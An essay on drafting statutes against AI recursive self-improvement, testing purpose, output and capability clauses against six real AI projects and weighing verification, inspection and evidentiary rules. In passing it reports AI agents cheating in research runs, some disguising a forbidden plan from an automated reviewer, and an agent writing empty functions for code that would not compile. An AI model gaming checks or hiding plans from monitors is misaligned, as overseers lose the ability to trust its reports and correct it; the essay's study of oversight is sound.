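Tracking people is more practical if few of them matter. A note to the treaty cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing needed to develop a frontier model. But automation weakens this method, because a laboratory with thousands of AI research agents may need fewer famous researchers, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to track and interview.

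Federal evaluators who request figures on unreviewed work under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act could also ask how the company calculated them, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The method matters because "review" could mean several things. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, but only about 50 cases a week reach a human. Depending on whether automated checks count, the company could describe almost all of this work as reviewed or almost none of it. Even an honestly reported figure would mainly indicate how much humans were involved, and would not show what the work was for or whether it produced a gain.

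On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the withheld facts. Other evaluators have less access, and some need approval to publish.

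The November assessment was a separate project that began before these promises, according to a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so the embedded team has not yet shown how useful its access is. Independence is also an issue. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but another of Anthropic's evaluators, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with the company, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A foreign government would object to an evaluator that is friendly to the company, even though a defence lawyer would not.

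OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, these organisations can see intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to some staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six, for example, will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told reporters that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

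These first assessments examine whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch them. None is designed to measure how fast AI is improving OpenAI's models, so any evidence they produce for clause O would be a by-product.

Redactions restrict what evaluators can publish, but a confidentiality agreement doesn't generally block a grand jury subpoena. An American prosecutor could therefore probably obtain METR's unredacted notes. However, a laboratory that expected its evaluators' notes to be used in court would have good reason to show the evaluators less.

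### Why software progress is hard to prove between states

Arms inspectors usually look for objects, but an improvement in a training method can be a few lines of code. According to Scher (2025), *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. Other governments can find a building like that. An experiment like Karpathy's runs on a single GPU, so its electricity use would not distinguish it from a household.

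Even a large data centre reveals little about what it is computing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or test new optimisers. Scher, who helped write MIRI's treaty, discusses limiting the connections between groups of chips. This would make a big training run very inefficient, because the groups have to exchange data constantly. But it would hardly affect automated research, which can consist of hundreds of small experiments that don't need to exchange data. Inspectors could also have the owner declare what the chips computed, then rerun a small part elsewhere to check. This could expose a false declaration, but they would still have to judge whether a truthfully declared experiment was forbidden. Scher says that verifying a research ban "looks pretty hard" and calls it a weak point of MIRI's plan.

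A clean inspection therefore gives little reassurance about software research. Suppose a government believes there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is breaking the treaty. If it suspects a hidden data centre, which inspectors would find nine times out of ten, a clean inspection lowers that chance to about 4 percent. If it suspects software research, which they would find only twice in ten, the chance falls only to about 26 percent. In the second case the government learns almost nothing, and a rival that is complying has no good way to clear itself.

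Better access would help inspectors, but it could also spread the improvements that a ban on self-improvement is meant to prevent, a risk that nuclear inspections largely avoid. To confirm that a new method needs less computing, an inspector normally has to see the method, and can then take that knowledge back to their own country. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly on the grounds that publishing the cause of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. A government would worry about a foreign inspector for the same reason.

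Nuclear experts faced a similar problem with warheads, whose designs are secret. From 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show the inspector only a red or green light. An AI equivalent might run the old and new training methods on a sealed computer and report only the ratio G. The host would have to trust that the computer didn't leak the host's code, and the inspector couldn't be sure that the host had loaded the method it really uses.

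## How would each definition decide six real cases?

Six AI projects from 2025 and 2026 avoid most of these problems of proof because the people who ran them published what they did and usually why. No law in force prohibited any of the six. The main question is how the three model clauses would apply to them.

The six cases use the same values for the blanks in the clauses as the earlier examples. Clause O limits the efficiency ratio G to 1.10, and clause C covers any system that succeeds on at least half of a set of eight-hour AI research tasks.

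### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's general-purpose agent for improving algorithms. A person gives it a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. Gemini models propose changes, the evaluator scores them, and the best versions go into a database that supplies the next round.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the kernel, the small program that does the calculation on the chip, 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The agent runs on Gemini, so it helped speed up the training of its own underlying models. It also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip and found a scheduling rule that frees 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The company also tried it on over 50 open problems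 in mathematics, and it improved on the best known solution in about 20 percent of them.

The answer under clause P differs by run, because each run has its own purpose. The run on Gemini's kernel breached the clause from the start, since it aimed to reduce the computing needed for training. The mathematical runs were legal. The chip circuit and the scheduling rule are doubtful cases, because they give Google more computing for its money but don't reduce the amount that any model needs, and Google can use the extra for email as well as AI.

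The evaluator is usually good evidence of purpose. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies it. Code that counts touching spheres is clearly not AI research. But *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to make Google's AI chips compute on encrypted data faster. Code that times an encryption kernel probably looks much like code that times a Gemini kernel, so an inspector would have to find out where the finished program runs.

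Under clause O, the kernel is legal by a wide margin. If training takes 99 percent as long as before, G is 1 / 0.99 ≈ 1.01, which is about three days of ordinary progress at a trend of threefold a year. No improvement to this kernel alone could push G past the limit of 1.10. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 percent less time. Since this saved 1 percent of total training time, the kernel must have taken up roughly 5 percent of it. Even if the kernel had taken no time, G would have reached only about 1.06. It would take about ten separate improvements of 1 percent to exceed the limit.

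The result also depends on the unit in which the statute measures computing. The new kernel does the same arithmetic faster, so the number of operations in the training run doesn't change. If the statute measures computing in operations, as the treaty drafts do, G is exactly 1, and an agent could make training ten times as fast without any gain under the statute. If it measures chip time, a faster chip would count as an improvement in the training method unless the comparison uses the same hardware.

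Clause C is harder to apply. The leading models of early 2025 fell far short of eight-hour tasks; Anthropic estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle tasks of about an hour and a half. With its evaluator and database, however, AlphaEvolve replaced weeks of expert work on kernels with days of automated experiments. It would pass many research tasks that have an automatic score and fail any that require it to decide what to investigate, so whether clause C covers it depends on the mix of tasks. A ban would also have greater consequences now that AlphaEvolve is on general sale through Google Cloud, as it has been since July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). They suggest using it for chip design and the search for drug molecules.

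### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes the software around a language model but not the model itself. The system started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analysed the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it still worked and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

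The success rate on SWE-bench, a test of whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20 to 50 percent while the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. The agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to try a task several times and choose the best attempt. The improvements also worked with another model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agents scored 19.0 and 59.5 percent, respectively.

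This is the clearest breach of clause P among the six cases. The paper's introduction describes an investigation into "safely automating the search for ever-better AI", which a prosecutor could quote as evidence of the researchers' aim. The researchers used sandboxes and human oversight, but these precautions don't show that they had a different aim.

Whether the agent breached clause O depends on what counts as an "AI system". If the term includes the software around the model, the breach is almost as clear. Causation is unusually easy to prove, because the model stayed the same and the archive records every change. The size of the gain has to be converted, because clause O's limit refers to computing and SWE-bench measures a success rate. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, a rise from 20 to 50 percent is a capability gain of ln 4 / α ≈ 1.39 / α, where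 α is the steepness of the benchmark. At their average value of k, a G of 1.10 corresponds to a gain of only 0.168 × ln 1.10 ≈ 0.016, so the agent would have stayed within the limit only if α were about 87 or more. On such a steep benchmark, the leading models would rise from 20 to 80 percent in about three weeks, but Anthropic notes that models took two years to get from low single digits to near the top of SWE-bench. If the conversion works for agents at all, the gain exceeded the limit.

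There was no gain if "AI system" means only the trained model, as it does in the first research category of the treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Clause C would have allowed the experiment, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not complete even half of a set of eight-hour research tasks. The bill by Sanders and Casar might have prohibited it, because the bill targets systems that can modify their own functions, which was most of what this agent did. Clause C would give a different result today, because the code is public and anyone can connect it to a current model.

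Clause P fits later systems less well. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes successors that can also edit the improvement procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem. Clause P would not cover this self-improvement if the customer only wanted a bug fixed.

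### Two research projects that failed

Most tests of automated research give the agent a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

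The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments, with no human help except to fix a fault in the agent software. But the research was poor, and the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, dropped them after small, unconvincing tests, and written up negative results. Their own automated reviewers kept recommending rejection, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent.

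Clause O doesn't apply, because nothing improved. Clause P doesn't seem to apply either, because Kirgis and colleagues wanted to measure what agents can do, and neither of their research questions was about raising capability.

But one step in the preparation does fall under clause P. After disappointing pilot runs, the team asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' software to prevent the same failures. They wanted better agents only to make the test fair, but that still counts as a purpose under the Model Penal Code, even though the attempt had limited success. A serious test of a system's ability usually needs some work like this, and here the people doing it included staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

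Opus 4.8 is a hard case for clause C. The earlier Opus 4.6 could already handle 12-hour software tasks, so Opus 4.8 would probably pass half of the eight-hour tasks if most of them were engineering. On open-ended research, it failed both attempts. This is weak evidence about its true success rate, since a system that succeeds half the time fails two independent attempts one time in four. The comparison with the human authors is also uneven, because they had spent months on their papers. A rerun of the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so a fault in one company's model is a less likely explanation.

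The reviewers had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But Anthropic, which has the opposite incentive, published results that give some support to their conclusion about judgement. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then asked its models for a better next step. An AI judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

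### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to make other models safer. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes on one chip per attempt. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

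The score shows what the agents were working towards. For each safety benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rises from 40 to 70 percent has closed half of the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. With fractions of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the mean is about 0.43, and if one score doesn't improve, the mean is zero. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

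The methods worked on all ten failures and on larger models. Human researchers with AI safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven failures they covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't present it as a direct comparison.

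Clause P permits all this without a safety carve-out, because the experiment only required capability to stay above a minimum and nobody was trying to raise it. But the same agents and software would be doing capability research if mathematics and programming tests replaced the safety benchmarks, so an inspector would have to check the list of benchmarks on every run. The inspector could not rely on the agents' own descriptions, because monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of these the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer.

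Clause O probably permits the work too, but the evidence is thin because the capability check tested only for losses. A method that made the model 20 percent better at mathematics would have passed. The answer also depends on how capability is defined, since a model that invents fewer facts is arguably more capable. An earlier Anthropic project is harder to classify. Agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, and success was measured by how well the strong model then performed. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. That is a large capability gain over the human researchers' method, but no gain over ordinary training on correct answers.

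Clause C would probably ban the agents, since they did a full cycle of research on tasks with clear scores. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a human researcher's time.

In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the early version reached 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. An AI system was helping to build a stronger one, which is half of the loop that defines recursive self-improvement. Clause P would allow the experiment because its aim was alignment.

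### Anthropic's training-code test

Clause P permits the test in which each new Anthropic model speeds up the code that trains a small AI model, because the aim is only to measure the new model.

Clause O, read literally, prohibits this. If "computing" means chip time, the code that Mythos Preview produced in April 2026 has a G of about 52, and even Opus 4's threefold speed-up in May 2025 was far above the limit of 1.10. The clause applies even though the small model is useless and Anthropic discards the code.

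A defence lawyer would challenge the baseline, because nobody would use the slow starting code in practice. Suppose the best known code runs 50 times as fast as the starting code. Then Mythos Preview's contribution is 52 / 50 = 1.04, and the test is legal. If the best known code is only 40 times as fast, the contribution is 1.30 and the test is a breach. To protect honest testing, the statute would have to require a comparison of every gain with the best method known at the time, and someone would have to identify that method for each toy problem.

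Clause C makes the same test almost compulsory, because a developer who must not hold a system above the limit has to find out what the system can do, and a timed research task is an obvious way to do that. A statute with both clauses could therefore punish a laboratory under clause O for checking that it complies with clause C. The result under clause C would also have changed within a year, since Opus 4 fell short of a day's human work on this task and Mythos Preview far exceeded it. One task is not enough to decide the case, but METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview supports the same conclusion.

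### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release memory manually. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust, another language, detects a large share of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a full year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust by hand.

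The translation took 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files. Dozens of copies of Claude then translated all 1,448 files, and two other copies checked each change for errors. The first attempt to compile the parts together produced about 16,000 errors, which 64 copies divided among themselves. Bun's existing tests, which contain a million assertions, showed whether the new version behaved like the old one. Sumner watched the process throughout and changed the instructions when it went wrong, for example when Claude wrote empty functions in place of ones that would not compile.

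Sumner wanted fewer crashes, and nothing in the project was research into AI, so clause P doesn't apply. Clause O is slightly harder to apply, because Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his own computer and found an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files. Claude had therefore rewritten part of the software that Claude Code depends on. If crashes had previously ruined one session in a hundred, removing them all would raise the number of successful sessions by about 1 percent. That is far below the limit, but Anthropic might have to measure the increase to prove it.

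Clause C would probably have stopped the port, even though translating code against a complete set of tests is not research and does not prove research ability. Fable 5 is a newer model than Mythos Preview, and a system that can organise and debug a million new lines of code would very likely pass half of a set of eight-hour research tasks. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues mention, so the public version might be legal if the statute took such limits into account. If the statute instead covered what the model could do with those limits removed, Sumner could not have legally used Fable 5 for the port.

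Ordinary users have already experienced some of this. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls meeting Sumner when US export controls had made Fable unavailable.

### The verdicts compared

| Case | Clause P | Clause O | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Banned for Gemini's kernel, allowed for mathematics, doubtful for chips and scheduling | Allowed, at about 1 percent | Doubtful, depends on the share of tasks with automatic scores |
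| Darwin Gödel Machine | Banned | Banned if the agent's software counts, otherwise allowed | Allowed in 2025, probably banned with a current model |
| Two failed research projects | Allowed, except for the work on the agents' software | Allowed | Doubtful, banned if engineering is enough |
| Automated alignment researchers | Allowed | Probably allowed, but not tested | Probably banned |
| Training-code test | Allowed | Banned on a literal reading | Allowed for Opus 4, probably banned for Mythos Preview |
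| Port of Bun | Allowed | Almost certainly allowed | Probably banned |

None of the six cases clearly breached all three clauses. The Darwin Gödel Machine came closest, and repeating it with a current model might breach all three, though a stronger model would leave less room to improve the system's software.

Clauses P and C disagree most. Clause C would probably ban the alignment researchers' work, the port of Bun and the later runs of the training-code test, all of which clause P would allow. Only clause P would ban the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Clause C's verdicts depend more on the date of the model than on what people did with it. It clearly bans nothing that ran on early 2025 models and probably bans most of what ran on 2026 models, whether the work was safety research or repairing a JavaScript program.

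Clause O bans the two cases that did least to advance the leading models and allows the one that directly sped up the training of such a model, because its limit is a ratio. Suppose a leading model needs chip time equivalent to 10²⁶ operations. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving would then be equivalent to 10²⁴ operations. If the small model in Anthropic's test takes five minutes on one chip, like Karpathy's, a 52-fold speed-up saves the equivalent of less than 3 × 10¹⁷. The allowed improvement therefore saves more than three million times as much computation as the banned one.

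A drafter who wants to stop AI systems from improving the most powerful models faster than people can check would surely allow the port of Bun, the two failed projects and the training-code test. The alignment researchers are a harder case, because the work is valuable but the software would serve capability research equally well. Of the rest, only AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini affected a leading model, and a 1 percent gain should be slow enough for people to check. By this standard, clause P gives the fewest wrong results and clause C the most. But all six projects come from people who were free to publish their aims, and the aim of the Darwin Gödel Machine would have been much harder to prove if its introduction had described only a better tool for fixing bugs.

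## Can a combined definition close the gaps?

Representative Casar wants a narrower ban on AI self-improvement in the next Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), he said on a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might even win Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill. Its text is closer to clause C than the sponsors' summaries suggest. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics. The first is the capacity to automate AI research and development or to "greatly accelerate" it. The bill sets no threshold for this capacity, and it mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it.

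A skinny bill would need a more precise definition. Its drafter could combine two of clauses P, O and C, or replace the element that is hardest to prove with one that is easier to prove.

### Purpose or effect

*No person may use an AI system for the purpose of raising AI capability, or with the effect of raising it by more than 10 percent.*

Under this clause the prosecutor can prove either the laboratory's aim, which its instructions to its agent may show, or the gain, and doesn't need both. The clause therefore covers failed attempts, which clause O misses, and accidental improvements, which clause P misses. A laboratory can still escape by hiding its aim and leaving the gain unmeasured. That is harder than doing only one, but a company that gives instructions orally can also postpone its tests.

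The drawback is that the combined clause bans everything that either P or O bans. Clause P bans at least part of three of the six projects from 2025 and 2026, and clause O bans two. Together they ban four, including Anthropic's training-code test, which only measures what a new model can do.

European competition law has used this structure since the 1950s. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. *Restrictions by object* (2014), on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, explains that courts look at an agreement's wording, objectives and context. "Object" does not mean purpose in the sense of a state of mind. The law firm Willkie gives price-fixing as an example of a restriction by object, whatever the parties intended. If an agreement is not restrictive by object, the authority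 has to explain how it causes harm and compare the market with what it would have been without the agreement. Clause O requires the same kind of comparison.

The *Cartes Bancaires* case shows how the two halves work together. A French bank-card group had adopted fees for member banks that issued many cards but signed up few shops. The European Commission found a restriction by object in 2007, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected the reasoning behind that finding in 2014. The Court's test, quoted in *The Object Identity* (Monti, 2024), is whether an agreement reveals "a sufficient degree of harm to competition" to make examining its effects unnecessary. Global Compliance News concludes that it is no longer enough for an agreement to be capable of negative effects. The Commission still won in 2016, when a lower EU court upheld its separate finding that the fees restricted competition by effect.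 The second half of the definition saved the case, but this took almost nine years from the original decision, long enough for an AI laboratory to train many generations of models.

Copying "object" into an AI statute would also be difficult because the category depends on experience. Lindén describes restrictions by object as general rules that courts have derived from repeatedly seeing certain kinds of agreement do harm. Courts have seen many price-fixing cartels but hardly any automated research. They might accept that an agent tuning the training code of a leading model has a forbidden object, but most other projects would be open to dispute. Mixed aims would also be a problem. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *What to consider restrictive by object* (2020), the Court of Justice essentially held in *Generics* that it could assume a restriction by object if an agreement served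 no other purpose. By that reasoning, a laboratory with a credible safety aim could defeat the first half of the clause, and the regulator would have to measure effects. Even in competition law, scholars disagree about the European test. Ibáñez Colomo considers it predictable in *Restrictions by object under Article 101(1) TFEU* (2024), while others find it elusive.

The EU AI Act uses a similar formula. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. DLA Piper (2025) notes that no human has to intend the deception, as long as the AI system uses such techniques. This avoids a weakness of clause P, which does not apply when an agent does something its operator never wanted. The Act can apply without intent partly because the penalties are fines on companies, of up to €35 million or 7 percent of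 worldwide turnover, and not prison.

Article 5 has further conditions that keep the formula from covering too much. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, with a plausible causal link to the techniques. The guidelines recommend a narrow reading because these prohibitions carry the Act's highest fines.

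A drafter could add a condition to the AI research clause too, and limit both halves to changes in how leading models are trained. Of the six projects, only AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini would then remain illegal. But a laboratory could let its agents develop a method on small models, which the ban doesn't cover, and then have its engineers apply it to the large one by hand.

### A licence to use able systems for AI research

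*No person may, without a licence, use an AI system that is able to do AI research at a stated level to do such research.*

This clause allows capable systems but restricts how people use them. The regulator has to prove that the system is capable and that it was used for AI research, but not that anyone wanted or obtained a more capable model. The port of Bun would be legal because translating a program from Zig to Rust isn't AI research.

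Khanna's planned bill follows this approach in part. Stan reports that the ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, and that the agency would license the training and deployment of models. In this account, a model falls under the ban if it recursively improves itself *or* if it alters its own main goals, its containment or its shutdown controls. The "or" would cover a system that improved itself while its objectives stayed fixed, whereas the "and" in Common Dreams' description might not. It will not be clear which description is right until the bill's text is published.

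The AI Act already restricts the use of a general ability in this way. A general-purpose system may be able to infer emotions, but employers and schools must not use it to infer those of their staff or students, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission divides responsibility between the provider and the user. Users must obey the ban and not bypass safeguards. Providers must take feasible measures against foreseeable misuse, prohibit the use in their contracts, and act when they learn of violations. They do not have to monitor everything their customers do. Under similar rules, Anthropic would have to forbid unlicensed AI research in its terms of use and respond to reports, but it would not have to read every customer's code.

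Laboratories would try to relabel the research. An agent that cleans up a database is doing ordinary engineering, even if the database will later train the next model. A statute that covers every such task would require much of the software industry to get licences, but one that covers only the design of training methods would leave out most of the work that agents do. A company could also use several systems that each fall below the capability threshold but reach it together, unless the law assesses them as one system.

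The clause affects more safety research than clause P does. Anthropic's alignment research and the work in the two failed papers would both need licences. If the agency took 60 days to approve each project, a two-day experiment like Anthropic's would take 62 days. The agency would therefore have to license laboratories or whole research programmes, which would favour companies with large legal departments. Exempting projects that use up to 1,000 GPU-hours a month would help. The exemption would cover most students and Karpathy, whose 700 five-minute experiments took only about 58 hours on one GPU.

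### A presumption that the developer can rebut

*If a person lets an AI system edit a model's training code and keep the changes that improve its test results, a court shall presume that the person's purpose was to raise AI capability, unless the person proves otherwise.*

This is clause P with an easier way to prove purpose. The prosecutor only has to prove what the agent did, and the developer, who knows more about the project than anyone else, has to explain why. A developer who says the work was safety research now needs evidence to support that claim.

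Human-rights law allows such presumptions within limits. The leading European case is *Salabiaku v France*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1988. According to Human Rights and Drugs' *Salabiaku v France, ECHR (1988)*, French police arrested Amosi Salabiaku at an airport with a bag containing ten kilograms of cannabis. He said it wasn't his. French customs law held anyone in possession of smuggled goods responsible for smuggling them. An appeal court acquitted him of importing drugs but upheld his conviction for the customs offence. The European Court found no violation, because the French courts had weighed the evidence and had not applied the presumption automatically. But it required states to keep presumptions "within reasonable limits" that take into account what is at stake and maintain the rights of the defence.

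The severity of the possible sentence can affect what a defendant must do to rebut a presumption. In 2004, Britain's highest court compared two laws. The first made drunk people in charge of a car prove that they were unlikely to drive it, and the court upheld this law, which carried up to three months in prison. The second made members of a banned organisation prove that they had joined before the ban and had since taken no part in its activities. The court reduced this burden for several reasons, including the maximum sentence of ten years. Defendants only had to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution then had to disprove that evidence beyond reasonable doubt.

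The difference can decide a case. Suppose jurors think there is a 60 percent chance that a laboratory wanted a more capable model and a 40 percent chance that it only wanted to test its safeguards. They must convict if the laboratory has to prove its harmless purpose on the balance of probabilities, but they must acquit under the ordinary rule or if the laboratory only has to raise the issue. For an offence with a 20-year sentence, European courts would probably insist on the last version, which is not much stronger than the inference jurors can already draw from an agent's script.

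American law is stricter about how the legislature words the rule. In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected an instruction that told jurors to presume intent unless the defendant rebutted it. However, in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), it allowed a state to make a murder defendant prove a mitigating emotional disturbance, because the disturbance was a separate defence and not the absence of an element of the crime. Congress could similarly make it a crime to run an agent on training code, with a defence for safety research. The prosecutor would not have to prove purpose, but the ban would no longer be purpose-based, because it would forbid a particular way of using agents and excuse people who could show a good reason.

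A laboratory could avoid the presumption by staying just outside the specified facts, for example by having an employee decide which changes to keep. It could also prepare a defence by writing safety memos for every project. Honest developers who kept poor records would find it harder to defend themselves. A student who ran an agent out of curiosity might be unable to prove that motive, while Anthropic could show that its training-code test is a standard evaluation.

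Competition law suggests that a right of rebuttal can be almost worthless in practice. In theory, companies can cite benefits to justify a restriction by object. But Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Effects based enforcement of Article 101 TFEU* (2012) reported that EU courts had not, in recent memory, overturned a finding that such a restriction was unjustified. A court that understood little about AI research might be equally sceptical of a laboratory's explanations.

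### A list that experts update

*No person may use an AI system in research of a kind that the agency has listed as banned.*

The regulator has to show only that an activity matches an entry on the list. Purpose, results and the system's ability don't matter in court, although the experts presumably consider them when they write the list. Researchers can also tell what is prohibited more easily from a list than from a phrase like "would improve model capabilities". Article VIII of the treaty published with If Anyone Builds It uses this method for research by people as well as by AI systems. Every state would send a representative to the division that maintains the categories, and researchers could ask the division to change them.

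The usual objection is that unelected officials would decide what is a crime. American courts have allowed this when the legislature gives the officials criteria. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug after 30 days' notice if this was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. A law telling an agency to ban AI research that "could lead to" superintelligence would give it much less guidance, because almost any advance in computing could meet that description.

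Legislators can keep some control over updates to a definition. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a federal testing programme for the most powerful systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that don't comply, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill defines these systems by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could replace this definition only with a rule that Congress approves, according to Congress Docket. Casar's House bill would let the new secretary adjust the threshold alone every year, which is faster but less democratic.

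Both methods face political objections. House Speaker Johnson argues that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to understand AI than the people developing it, Common Dreams reports. He uses this to argue against federal regulation, but it could equally support delegating the details to experts. Sanders and Casar propose that leading scientists advise the new department, but many of the best-qualified people have worked for the laboratories they would regulate.

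Delay is the more serious problem. Novichok was used in an attack in Salisbury in March 2018. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add that family of chemicals to its schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. By comparison, Anthropic's measure of the work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. The convention's members could wait because its purpose-based definition already covered Novichok. Under a ban that relied only on a list, a laboratory could lawfully use any new method until the agency banned it.

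Foreign laboratories could also learn from a detailed list which methods the experts consider most promising. If the agency kept the entries vague to avoid this, the list would no longer give the clear warning that makes lists attractive. Listing by topic also covers harmless work, such as a theoretical study of a banned method that no one intends to use.

### A computing threshold

*No person may train, modify or fine-tune an AI system that has used more than 10²⁵ operations of training without permission.*

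Proof is relatively simple, because an inspector needs only an estimate of the computing that went into the model. Nobody has to test what the model can do or ask why the laboratory trained it. Under Casar's bill, this rule would apply during the pause, before the new department's rules are in place.

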